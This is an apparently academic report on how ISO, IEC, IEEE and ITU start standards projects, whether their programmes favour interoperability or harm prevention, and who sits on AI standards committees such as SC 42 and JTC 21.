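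Proposal 26200 was for a standard on the evaluation, ethical use and interoperability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Voting on it closed on 9 December 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025). By 27 January 2026, ISO/IEC had returned it to the list of preliminary work items. The public entries don't include the vote count or a reason.

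An accepted proposal would normally have moved on to drafting, so this one probably fell short of a two-thirds vote or failed to attract enough experts, unless its backers withdrew it to rework it. Its scope may have put national bodies off, though there is no public evidence that it did. The proposal combined testing, bias, security, risk management, regulatory alignment and uses in particular industries, and it overlapped with work that SC 42 had already accepted. It also left out proprietary models, which include the most capable ones.

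ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI that responds to text with text, went through more smoothly. Members voted on it in a ballot that closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025), and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* (2025), a page from the German national body, dates the start of the project to 12 September. SC 42 had therefore already accepted the project when Singapore's agencies promoted it in April 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reported that month that Singapore had put the standard forward at SC 42's plenary there, as did IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO/IEC list it as a future technical specification, for which a working group has prepared a draft.

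The proposal was narrower than 26200. It covers red teaming, in which testers write prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria fixed in advance. It leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, and it will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. In the statement of purpose, ISO/IEC say that two existing documents on AI testing are too general for these systems. They add that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants common methods so that results are reproducible and comparable.

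That argument resembles the case for an interoperability standard, although the subject is safety. A company's test results are worth more to it if customers can compare them with other companies' results. The main promoters, however, were two government agencies, Enterprise Singapore and the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The Authority had already built testing tools for use in Singapore, so much of the preparation was done. Public sponsorship fits Besen and Saloner's account of who pays when the benefits are widely spread, though Singapore may also gain if the world tests AI the way its agencies do.

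### Extra steps for management system standards

A standard on research safety might well be a management system standard, like ISO 14001 or ISO/IEC 42001. These standards set out how an organisation makes policies, pursues them and checks its performance. ISO and IEC require a separate justification for a new management system standard before the ballot. A coordination group evaluates the justification. Its members include the committees responsible for such standards. A joint ISO/IEC task force then decides whether to approve the justification.

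The justification covers seven principles. For example, the standard should be compatible with other management system standards and usable by organisations of every size. The proposer should also assess whether the market needs audits against it. A standard for a single sector has to build on the general one without altering, duplicating or contradicting its requirements. A management standard for AI laboratories would therefore have to add to ISO/IEC 42001 without changing its existing requirements.

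One of the principles bars a management system standard from setting performance levels for an organisation's products or services, or methods for testing them. Such a standard could require a lab to decide which risks it will accept in its experiments and to check that its staff follow the decision, but a cap on the dangerous capabilities of the models the lab sells would need a different kind of standard.

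Guidance on applying an existing management system standard needs no new justification if ISO and IEC have already approved a justification for the parent standard. Guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001 to research would probably be the easiest document of this type to start, but also the easiest for a lab to ignore.

### Bringing in a finished text

An industry that has written safety rules in its own association can still take them to ISO and IEC. Until October 2026 there were two main ways to do this. One was the fast track. The other, particular to JTC 1, turned outside organisations' "publicly available specifications" into international standards. Rossi explains that a single adoption process has replaced both. (ISO and IEC still use the name "publicly available specification" for a type of document that their own committees write.)

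Under the new process, a participating member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison can propose a published document from any source, with the consent of the organisation that wrote it. The committee then holds a four-week ballot on whether to consider the text. If two-thirds of the votes are in favour, the text goes straight to the 12-week vote that an ordinary draft reaches only after months or years of work.

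An organisation that expects to submit several documents can apply to become a "recognized submitter". Approval again requires a two-thirds majority, in an eight-week ballot, and the status initially lasts two years. The organisation must normally submit its first document within six months. The votes on the organisation and its first document would take 24 weeks in all.

No country has to name experts for an adoption, because the text is already written. This removes the obstacle that defeated the proposal in ballot C, and it suits a subject on which a few companies have most of the expertise. But the committee can hardly change the text. If members' technical comments call for immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the submitter has agreed in advance to switch to the ordinary procedure.

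A document can go through this process whatever the reason it was written. An association of AI companies or a national committee could write a research safety standard without a law or customer in mind and submit it, though two-thirds of the members would still have to approve it. The American project on frontier AI, INCITS 594202x, might be submitted this way once it is published.

### Starting a project at IEEE or ITU

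An IEEE standard starts when a group of interested people or organisations takes its idea to a standards committee, usually one attached to an IEEE technical society. Countries play no part in this step. The committee then sponsors a project authorisation request. The form covers much the same points as ISO and IEC's, including the project's scope, the need for it, who has a stake in it and any similar work elsewhere. It also states whether individuals or organisations will make up the working group. A committee known as NesCom reviews the request and advises the IEEE Standards Association's board, which decides whether to approve it.

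A few committed engineers can get a project through IEEE's process if they find a sponsoring committee, without winning over two-thirds of the world's national bodies or recruiting experts from five countries. This may be one reason IEEE could begin a series on AI ethics in 2016, before SC 42 existed. It also makes the start of an IEEE project weaker evidence of demand among governments and companies than a successful ISO ballot.

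Work at ITU starts when a government or member company submits a written proposal to the study group responsible for the subject. The proposer names an editor and lists members who will support the work. The group then decides at a meeting, normally by consensus, whether to add the proposal to its programme. Companies cannot propose topics directly at ISO or IEC, as they can at ITU. The three organisations also share information about new work. In February, ISO (2026) circulated a list of new work items from all three, which makes it harder to duplicate a topic unnoticed.

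### Whether the rules would bar a research safety standard

Nothing in the ISO and IEC procedure excludes a standard on the safety of AI research. SC 42's scope is "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", and ISO/IEC JTC 1 includes trustworthiness, governance, and ethical and societal concerns in its programme. One of its working groups has a "potential AGI related topic" in its plans for five or more years ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) The new requirement to fit the business plan should not be much of an obstacle, because a proposer can explain why a topic falls outside the plan.

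Market relevance would be harder to show for research than for a product, because research is far from any sale. A proposer could point to insurers or public funders that would use the standard, or to a regulator that intended to cite it. Without such users, the proposer would have to argue that the labs themselves wanted common rules, and ask some of them to commit staff and money as proof. The procedure therefore favours topics with outside demand, but it also leaves room for an industry that is willing to fund rules limiting its own work.

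The proposer would also have to convince the committee that one approach could work in major markets around the world. ISO and IEC advise against pursuing a project as an international standard if it could not. Labs and governments disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities and how much risk to accept, so a modest first proposal, such as one on how to record experiments or report accidents, would have a better chance. SC 42 already has a project on reporting AI incidents.

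Rules of this kind are good evidence of who can start a standard, but not of who would want to. Five national bodies with experts to offer could open a project on research safety if enough of the others abstained, but the rules don't show why they have or have not tried.

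## Counts: what the bodies' programmes contain

The rules allow standards that aim to prevent harm, which raises the question of how many the bodies write. Cihon claims that most ISO, IEC and IEEE standards exist to make supply chains interoperable. Anyone could in principle test this by counting the standards in the catalogues, but it would take some work because ISO sorts its standards by industry and document type, not by purpose.

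### Where the claim comes from

Cihon supports the claim only by citing a whole book, Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers*, without a page number. In its opening chapter, Büthe and Mattli say that ISO and IEC account for about 85 percent of all international product standards. A year earlier, in *Standards for global markets* (2010), they put the share at about 80 percent. But both figures compare ISO and IEC with other standards bodies. They don't measure what the standards are for, so they would be the same if every ISO and IEC standard were about safety.

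Büthe and Mattli use "product standard" to mean any specification of the design or performance of manufactured goods, not just an interoperability standard. One of their first examples is a gas stove designed so that heat does not expand its parts and cause a leak. They treat interoperability as one of several uses of product standards, along with informing buyers, easing trade and protecting the public.

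One standard can also serve two of these purposes. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York, but most of them could only watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A standard hose coupling is a clear example of an interoperability standard, and it also serves safety by helping crews put out fires. Sorting such standards by purpose therefore requires judgment.

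The result also depends on which bodies are included. A table in the World Bank's report on standards (2025) lists eight organisations that have written about 79,000 standards between them. ISO and IEC wrote 28,570, or 36 percent. This does not contradict the 85 percent, because the table covers more than manufactured goods. Codex Alimentarius, the food standards programme of two United Nations agencies, has more than 14,000 standards, and the International Civil Aviation Organization has about 9,000. Governments run both, and much of their work concerns the safety of food and flight. The Internet Engineering Task Force has 7,661 documents, up from 1,748 in 2000, and most of its work is about getting networks to communicate. A count of only ISO and IEC standards therefore leaves out many safety and interoperability standards.

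### ISO's figures by industry

ISO (2024) reports that it had 25,111 standards and similar documents at the end of 2023 and registered 1,879 new projects during the year. Its breakdown has 17 sectors, six of which are shown here.

| Sector | Share of published documents | Share of new projects in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Information technology, graphics and photography** | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| **Mechanical engineering** | 14.2% | 11.3% |
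| **Transport** | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| **Health, medicine and laboratory equipment** | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| **Sustainability and environment** | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| **Security, safety and risk** | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The last two rows cover less than 4 percent of ISO's documents, but they leave out most safety standards, which are counted under the industry they apply to. For example, a standard on how well a train protects its passengers in a crash comes from the railway committee, and one on needle injuries comes from a committee on medical devices. Similarly, not every information technology standard is about interoperability, since that sector includes the committees on cybersecurity and AI.

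The table shows a modest shift in subject. Health has a larger share of new projects than of existing documents, and mechanical engineering has a smaller one. ISO's total had grown to 25,703 by 2024, according to its *Shaping the future through standards*. The World Bank counts only 20,953 ISO standards, probably because ISO's total includes technical reports and other documents that are not full standards.

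ISO also counts new proposals by year, committee sector and type of document, such as a full standard or a technical report. These figures cover only proposals from national bodies, not those from liaisons or committee secretariats. They also do not give the purpose of each proposal, which can be found only by reading the titles.

### The new work of August 2026

ISO, IEC and ITU publish joint lists of work items every month (ANSI, *ISO, IEC, and ITU December 2025 Listings of Work Items Published*, 2026). The August 2026 list (ISO, 2026) has 108 entries for ISO and 15 for IEC. Of the ISO entries, 51 were out for a vote, 40 had finished voting and 17 had become approved projects. The count below excludes the list's 101 ITU entries because they are texts that ITU approved or agreed that month, not new proposals.

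The table groups the 123 ISO and IEC entries by title. Each title goes into the first row whose rule it meets, so a standard that serves both safety and interoperability counts under harm.

| Group | Rule | ISO | IEC | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Concerns a danger to people or the environment, protection against one, or a way to measure one | 32 | 3 | 35 | 28% |
| **Interoperability** | Concerns an interface, a data format or a shared way of describing things | 11 | 3 | 14 | 11% |
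| **Vocabulary** | Defines terms | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6% |
| **Testing and measurement** | Sets out how to test or measure something else | 32 | 7 | 39 | 32% |
| **Other** | Everything else, mostly specifications, services and management | 26 | 2 | 28 | 23% |

The claim fails this test if it is read literally. Only 14 entries are about interoperability in the ordinary sense, and more than twice as many are about harm. The 14 include data exchange for systems that detect drones, an electronic interface for drilling rigs and a connector for optical fibres.

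Cihon's category of network standards is wider than plugs and data formats, however. It includes any standard that becomes more useful to a company as others adopt it. Vocabularies and test methods often qualify. For example, a supplier and its customer have less to argue about if they measure the water content of a plastic in the same way. Adding these two groups to interoperability gives 60 entries, or 49 percent. Most of the "other" group also helps buyers know what they are getting, as with the proposed specifications for stingless bee honey and cold-rolled steel. Including that group brings the total to 88 entries, or 72 percent. The counts therefore support the claim that most new standards serve buyers and sellers, but not that most serve interoperability.

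About ten of the decisions on what to count under harm are doubtful. One could remove child helplines, sustainability accounting for banks, fuses for solar power, brittle fracture in steel and the measurement of marine biodiversity. One could also add two strength tests for artificial limbs, controls on gas containers, a chemical test for electrical goods and a device that limits a ship's engine power. The share for harm could therefore range from 24 to 33 percent. The share for interoperability would vary less. It would fall to 10 percent without two proposals, on portable job credentials and on software for writing standards, and rise to 13 percent with two entries now under harm, on charging electric vehicles and on warning drivers about roadworks.

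A month is also a small sample. ISO registers well over a thousand projects a year, and some committees submit several at once, as when one proposed four tests for sprayed concrete in August. Adding more months would help, but a proposal can reappear on the list when its status changes, so anyone combining them would have to remove duplicates.

### Measuring a harm and limiting it

The 35 entries on harm are less of a problem for Cihon's argument than their number suggests. Sixteen of them only set out how to measure, test or account for something, such as the noise of large drones, the dust from sprayed concrete or the nickel that spectacle frames release. A manufacturer can follow a noise test exactly and still make a very loud drone. A regulator that wants to cap the noise needs such a test, but the cap has to come from the regulator or another standard.

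Many of the remaining standards protect the people who use a product or work with it, such as train passengers and nurses who handle needles. These people have some influence over the companies involved, because passengers buy tickets and employers may have to compensate injured staff. The incentive theory therefore predicts that companies will write some of these standards unprompted.

Nine of the 35 entries concern noise or the environment, where most of the harm falls on outsiders, people who are neither customers nor staff. Seven of these nine measure the harm or account for it. The other two are sustainability criteria for hydrogen production and a proposal on recycling aluminium cans into metal of the same grade. A few other entries also protect bystanders, such as safety requirements for liquid hydrogen terminals at ports. Titles are an imperfect guide, but these suggest that few new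 international standards limit harm to outsiders, although many concern it.

None of the 123 entries deals with the safety of scientific research, but one would standardise performance tests for the superconducting magnets in fusion devices, even though electricity from fusion is not yet sold. A subject can therefore reach a committee long before it has a mass market. The magnets do already have buyers, though, who want to know that they work.

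### Cihon's count of AI projects

Cihon sorted the AI standards projects under way at SC 42 and IEEE in January 2019 by purpose, using his four categories. The table shows the number in each, counting SC 42's two drafts separately.

| | Product | Process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Enforced** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Twelve of the 17 entries are network standards, and none governs safety in research. The two SC 42 drafts covered terminology and a general framework for machine learning. The other 15 entries were 14 numbered IEEE projects, P7000 to P7013, and an IEEE certification programme for the transparency, accountability and bias of AI systems.

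Cihon's classification is open to question. The table lists P7003, on algorithmic bias, as a network standard, though biased software mostly hurts the people it makes decisions about, who are seldom its buyers. It lists P7004 and P7005, on data about children and employees, as enforced standards. Yet Cihon's appendix describes all three in nearly the same words, as certification frameworks. Certification doesn't determine the category, because companies also seek it under network standards, and Cihon does not explain the choice for each project.

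At least three more projects belong with the original five if the test is whether a project addresses harm to someone other than the organisation that follows the standard. Adding P7003, P7002 on data privacy, and P7013 on the accuracy of facial recognition for different groups of people brings the count to eight of 17. A looser test would include every IEEE project, since even those on transparency and wellbeing had ethical aims. The count would then be 15, excluding only the two SC 42 drafts.

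The two counts differ partly because Cihon sorts standards by who has a reason to follow them, while the recount sorts them by who could get hurt. A company might adopt a method for reducing bias because its customers demand one or because biased software works badly, and then the standard would need no further enforcement. But these standards did not exist yet in 2019, so nobody could observe who would follow them. The figure of 12 out of 17 is therefore a forecast about incentives, and weak evidence that standards bodies neglect harm.

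In a statement that Cihon quotes, IEEE called the P7000 series "unique" among its standards. It said that more traditional standards focused on "technology interoperability, safety and trade facilitation", while these dealt with questions where technology and ethics meet. Interoperability thus describes IEEE's older catalogue, which includes Ethernet and Wi-Fi, better than its AI series, though IEEE also listed safety as a traditional concern.

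IEEE started most of the projects in this series before any government had passed a general law on AI, which suggests that a body can take up ethical topics without a legal requirement. But that doesn't mean companies will follow the resulting standards. Cihon found no IEEE standards that governments had made mandatory, and no IEEE equivalent of ISO's successes with enforced standards. He also warned that the certification programme could fail if nobody outside the companies checked their claims.

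### What became of fail-safe design

The project closest to Cihon's concern was P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state when something goes wrong. For example, a train's brakes come on if it loses power. In its July 2017 project request, IEEE promised "clear procedures for measuring, testing, and certifying a system's ability to fail safely". Cihon thought such a standard might influence research as well as products, depending on its final scope.

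IEEE published the standard in 2024 as IEEE 7009-2024, about seven years after the request. A project for a full standard at ISO or IEC would have reached its time limit well before then. The standard is evidence that engineers can write down how to prevent harm without a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence against Cihon's forecast, because it covers how to design a system, not how a laboratory should run its experiments. A lab could build a model with an excellent shutdown mechanism and still be careless about who has access to the model during training.

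### From definitions to guidance

SC 42's programme was small in 2019. Besides the two drafts and some work on big data that it had inherited, it had four technical reports under way. One collected uses of AI. The other three dealt with bias, the robustness of neural networks and trustworthiness in general, so half of its AI work already concerned things that could go wrong. But technical reports only provide information and don't set requirements.

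By September 2025 harm was a regular subject of SC 42's active projects, which included work on generative AI and incident reporting. The committee had also published ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO presents as the first global standard on AI management systems. Organisations can be certified against it, so the committee has gone beyond describing problems. But the standard lets each organisation set its own limits, and the planned document on testing will not set figures either. SC 42 has become much more willing to write about harm than to set limits on it, a pattern also found in ISO's new work generally.

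Committees other than SC 42 have also taken up AI, and three of their ISO titles for August 2026 mention it. They concern tourism data, the use of AI in space systems, and the safety and ethics of AI in drones. The last would apply existing AI standards to aviation, so some of SC 42's work may matter most when an industry with its own safety regulators adopts it.

ITU's part of the August list has more on AI, including new texts on how to assess AI models that interpret images, how to make such models more robust, and how AI agents from different developers can work together. The text on agents is a partial exception to Roberts and Ziosi's finding that advanced AI has created little demand for technical interoperability. Agents that book, buy and negotiate for different people have to deal with one another. As companies deploy more of them, network standards for AI should become more common,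 and they will compete with safety work for the same experts' time.

### What the counts leave out

A list of projects shows what people proposed, not necessarily what they wanted. ISO's search for the August list covered proposals open for voting, proposals whose voting had closed and approved projects, but not the stage it uses for rejected proposals, so a topic that fails its ballot is no longer counted. A topic that nobody proposed is even harder to detect, whether companies opposed it, no one could pay for a draft or the experts thought it premature.

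Claims about why standards are missing are hard to test from a catalogue. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) says that the absence of crucial standards often results from corporate influence or geopolitical competition, and it lists the risks of emerging technologies among the areas with too little standardisation. That may well be right, but the catalogue would look the same if the experts hadn't agreed on what to write. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need ballot records, interviews or histories of particular standards.

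Counts also depend on how fast committees work, and commercial disputes can slow them. Simcoe found that disputes added eight months to internet standards projects. Suppose a committee working on interoperability standards can handle ten projects at a time and normally finishes each in two years, so it publishes five standards a year. An eight-month delay to each project would cut that to 3.75, a quarter fewer, even though companies want the standards as much as before, and perhaps more, since they are fighting over them. A low count can therefore reflect disputes over standards that companies value highly.

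Finally, a count gives every document the same weight, so the four proposed tests for sprayed concrete count for four times as much as the widely adopted ISO 14001. Counting pages instead does not solve the problem, but it changes the results considerably. Information technology has 21 percent of ISO's documents and 33 percent of its pages, by ISO's figures. The number of users would be a better measure, but companies can follow most standards without telling anyone. For research safety, the choice of measure could make a large difference, because one short standard that the five or six leading AI laboratories followed would matter more than dozens that they ignored.

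## Surveys and interviews: who takes part and why

To find out why some topics reach a committee and others don't, researchers have asked companies how they learn about new standards and why they help write them, and interviewed members of AI committees. Most respondents already take part in standards work, so their answers are better evidence of why people take part than of why others don't.

### Hearing about a proposal in time

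In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel products. They received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 percent, which is about twice what business surveys usually get.

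The survey tested Büthe and Mattli's theory of institutional complementarity, which holds that a company's influence on international standards depends on how well its country's system fits with ISO and IEC. Most European countries have a single national body, which passes news from ISO and IEC down to companies and combines their views into one position. The United States has several hundred organisations that write standards, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with one another and treat news of international work as a benefit for their own members. An American company may therefore hear of a proposal late and then find other American companies arguing for something different. International committees try hard to accommodate a country's objections, but they can't if its experts disagree with one another.

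| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Expect more standards to be written internationally** | 87% | 95% |
| **Think standards should be written first and foremost internationally** | 52% | 93% |
| **Typically hear of a new standard at the preliminary planning stage** | under 7% | over 11% |
| **Have typically heard of it by the public enquiry** | under 70% | 83% |
| **Often ask their national standards body to act for them** | 3% | 16% |

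The public enquiry is the last stage at which companies can influence a standard's technical content. By these figures, more than 30 percent of the American firms and 17 percent of the European ones typically hear about a standard too late to do so. Most firms in both groups said that early involvement was important to their success. Few asked their governments for help, which counts against the idea that powerful states decide what the standards contain.

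Büthe and Mattli also compared firms that were similar in other ways, such as their exports, committee experience and the cost of adapting to the proposed standard. European firms were still 11.5 percentage points less likely to be involved rarely or never. When they controlled for the other factors, a firm's size made no difference. Wakke, Blind and de Vries, by contrast, found that larger service companies in the Netherlands were more likely to take part in formal standards work. The two results may be compatible, because the Dutch study looked only at a national body and at a different kind of business.

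European firms may also like international standards because European countries together have many votes at ISO and IEC, while the United States has one. But the difference in votes would not explain why American firms hear of proposals later, so the theory still adds to the explanation.

The survey is mostly about who influences a standard after someone proposes it, and less about how topics are chosen. American firms did, however, report slightly more often that the initial proposals differed from their current practice. All the respondents were manufacturers, so the survey provides no comparison between companies and the people their products might harm. But if a chemical company with a standards manager can miss a proposal, the residents of a nearby town are likely to miss it too.

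### Why German manufacturers attend

In 2008, Blind and Mangelsdorf asked German manufacturers of machinery and electrical equipment what they hoped to gain from standards work (*Motives to standardize*, 2016). They received 375 replies, a response rate of about 9 percent, and used the 268 from companies active in such work. Each company rated twelve motives from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance).

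| Rank | Motive | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make regulations industry-friendly | 1.18 |
| 2 | Get the company's own content into standards | 0.82 |
| 3 | Prevent standards that conflict with its interests | 0.79 |
| 4 | Solve the industry's technical problems | 0.77 |
| 5 | Gain a head start in knowledge | 0.70 |
| 6 | Prevent or anticipate regulation | 0.64 |
| 7 | Learn from undocumented committee discussions | 0.59 |
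| 8 | Reduce barriers to trade | 0.55 |
| 9 | Open up new markets | 0.54 |
| 10 | Achieve compatibility with makers of complementary products | 0.49 |
| 11 | Keep track of other firms' technical knowledge | 0.35 |
| 12 | Solve the company's own technical problems | −0.06 |

Many neighbouring scores are too close for their order to mean much, but first place is well ahead of the rest. Regulation also came top when Blind and Mangelsdorf combined the twelve motives into five groups. It averaged 0.91, ahead of company interests (0.81), knowledge (0.55), access to markets (0.53) and technical solutions (0.35).

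Compatibility's low rank is surprising if standards exist mainly to make products work together. The motives ranked second and third, however, are to be expected from firms that agree they need a standard but prefer different formats.

The top motive supports the view that companies take part because of the law. European product law sets essential health and safety requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, so a manufacturer that doesn't take part lets its competitors write the rules it will have to meet. Blind and Mangelsdorf conclude that the main aim is to prevent mandatory regulation. Their ranking doesn't quite support this, since preventing or anticipating regulation came only sixth. Companies seem to have been more interested in shaping rules they expected anyway.

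"Industry-friendly" could mean that a standard gives the same protection at lower cost or that it gives less protection, and the survey does not distinguish between the two. Blind and Mangelsdorf warn that standards work gives companies another way to influence regulation for their own benefit, and they recommend including consumer and environmental groups.

Two industry associations helped design the questionnaire, and none of the twelve motives it listed was to protect users or the public. A company that cared about safety for its own sake could have said so only by writing it in under "other strategies", so the results don't show how common that motive is. The results also come from a country where the law makes heavy use of standards, and companies elsewhere may have less reason to think about regulation.

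### Who sits on the AI committees

The best public evidence on who writes AI standards concerns Europe. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies made up of national ones, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21. It is writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other online sources to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved. Corporations employed 54 of them, consultancies 24, universities or think tanks 23, and civil society organisations 13, while the other 29 fell outside these groups. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one representative.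 Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

The balance was similar on the national committees that decide how each country votes. More than half the members in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands came from industry. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A large company can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made the same point and turned out to share a manager.

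The count of 143 is incomplete and relies on what people choose to put online. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300. In its response, the Commission accepted that industry still had a majority, but argued that highly technical standards need industry's input. It added that civil society was much better represented than in work on other product safety laws.

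In February 2026, the European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent to its members in March 2025, and said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, and the results are on a platform that only participants can use.

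Membership may have changed between the two counts, but the difference could also come from different ways of classifying consultants. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, corporations would make up only 38 percent of it, and both sides could be right about the same people. The important question is who pays the consultants, and they don't have to disclose that publicly.

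Member counts can also be misleading because few members write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which gives it more influence than its numbers alone would give it.

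Money is part of the reason for the imbalance. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought civil society faced prohibitive barriers to taking part, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. European law tries to compensate. According to the European Commission, the Union gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. These groups can comment and help with drafting but cannot vote.

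CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

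Less information is available about SC 42, the international committee. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the most recent figures for ISO as a whole come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 percent. An anonymous expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that requirements "cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying had often limited international AI standards to recommendations. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many stakeholders preferred standards on best practice to enforceable requirements.

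This would help to explain why SC 42 writes so much about harm but seldom sets limits on it. Harm is on the agenda despite industry's majority, but if the expert is right, that majority has affected how much the standards require.

### Fifty interviews on AI standards

Roberts and Ziosi published the most detailed interview study of AI standards in June 2025. They interviewed 50 experts from formal standards bodies, rival institutions such as business consortia, and governments and companies that use standards. They wanted this mixture because people inside a standards body have an interest in it having work to do. People in rival institutions have the opposite interest, so including both balances these biases without removing them.

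The interviews focused on fairness in large language models. Researchers have studied bias in AI for years, but language models make it harder to deal with. They learn from text that reflects society's prejudices, and other companies build products on them, so a bias in one model can spread to many products. The interviewees thought international standards could help somewhat and described four obstacles.

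Companies have little incentive to adopt AI standards. A few standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are used, but interviewees called these exceptions. Companies also face a confusing number of similar documents from consortia and government institutes. Laws and certificates could encourage adoption, but a language model changes so often that its certificate may soon be out of date. Certifying the organisation instead of the model might work better.

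Fairness also involves disputes about values, but standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, it is a possible sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's and fails the test. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. An international committee can avoid such conflicts by describing a procedure and leaving the ethical choice to others. ISO and IEC's technical report on bias, for example, treats it as a special case of inaccuracy.

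Interviewees said that AI committees were diverse by the usual measures, but that civil society, small companies and poorer countries lacked the time and money to participate fully. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Delegates from poorer countries often abstained, which leaves the decision on a new proposal to the countries that do vote.

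One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. This one person's impression has since become a general claim in ITU's governance report, which states, without mentioning an interviewee, that these companies' staff attend for up to 80 hours a week.

The last obstacle is speed, because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write and AI models can change considerably in that time. Efforts to include more people have sometimes caused further delay, because some newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. Wider participation might therefore make standards fairer but also slower to produce.

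Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which are already well understood, and leave "leading-edge" ones to newer institutions. For example, a formal standard might set out how a company should organise the testing of its models. A consortium such as MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, or a government AI safety institute would supply the tests and update them as the models changed.

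Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is for newer institutions to replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. They reject this because standards meant to prevent harm, unlike internet standards, need outside pressure, and formal bodies can supply some of it through their links to governments and certification schemes. The second is for formal bodies to use their faster procedures more often, but this could weaken their search for consensus and would still be slower than a consortium.

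Fairness is only one case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. Disputes over values make it harder to standardise than many safety topics. Countries can write a rule about who may copy a model's files, for instance, without agreeing on what discrimination is.

### The developers who stayed away

Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards bodies. These companies had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn how it is done. Unlike internet products, their products did not need interoperability standards to function. They took part in newer, faster institutions instead.

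This fits the incentive theory, but it complicates the idea that industry controls the agenda by taking part. Established technology firms had the most influence on these committees, while some of the companies that knew the most about advanced AI were absent. Without those companies, a committee could still write about safety, but it would have found it harder to be precise.

OpenAI may also have had legal reasons to stay away. JTC 21's main task is to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as those in education and employment. The EU set out the details of its rules for general-purpose models in a separate code of practice, so a company that mainly builds such models had less to gain from JTC 21 than the German manufacturers did from their committees.

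Concern for secrecy may also keep some companies out of standards work. According to Blind and Mangelsdorf, earlier research found that companies are more likely to join as they spend more on research, but only up to a point. Companies that spend heavily on research risk revealing their results in committee. Smaller firms put more weight on learning from others. Leading AI laboratories may be reluctant to join because they have a lot of research to protect and may not expect to learn much from other members.

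The evidence on other developers is less clear. Corporate Europe Observatory found Google employees on JTC 21 and both Google and Meta on the British committee, but it did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies it found. The French company Mistral was among the 23 European organisations that Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed about the planned AI Act standards, though this doesn't show that Mistral helped to write them.

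There is no clear public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has since become a regular participant in SC 42 or JTC 21. Leading developers can now take part in standards work through a project of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. They may also start attending committee meetings if their AI agents need to work with other companies' agents. Joining committees on agent protocols while still avoiding those on safety would be good evidence for the incentive theory.

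### Unwilling or not ready

The interviews suggest an alternative to the incentive theory. Standards bodies may not have taken up a safety topic because experts do not yet know what the standard should require, however hard anyone pushes for it. Both explanations predict few standards on the safety of advanced AI research today, so the current shortage does not help to choose between them, but they make different predictions in other situations.

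| Situation | If incentives decide | If technical knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree on a method, but no outsider demands a standard** | No standard, or one that few companies follow | A standard |
| **Experts disagree, but a law or large customer demands a standard** | An early standard, perhaps a poor one | Delay, or only general guidance |
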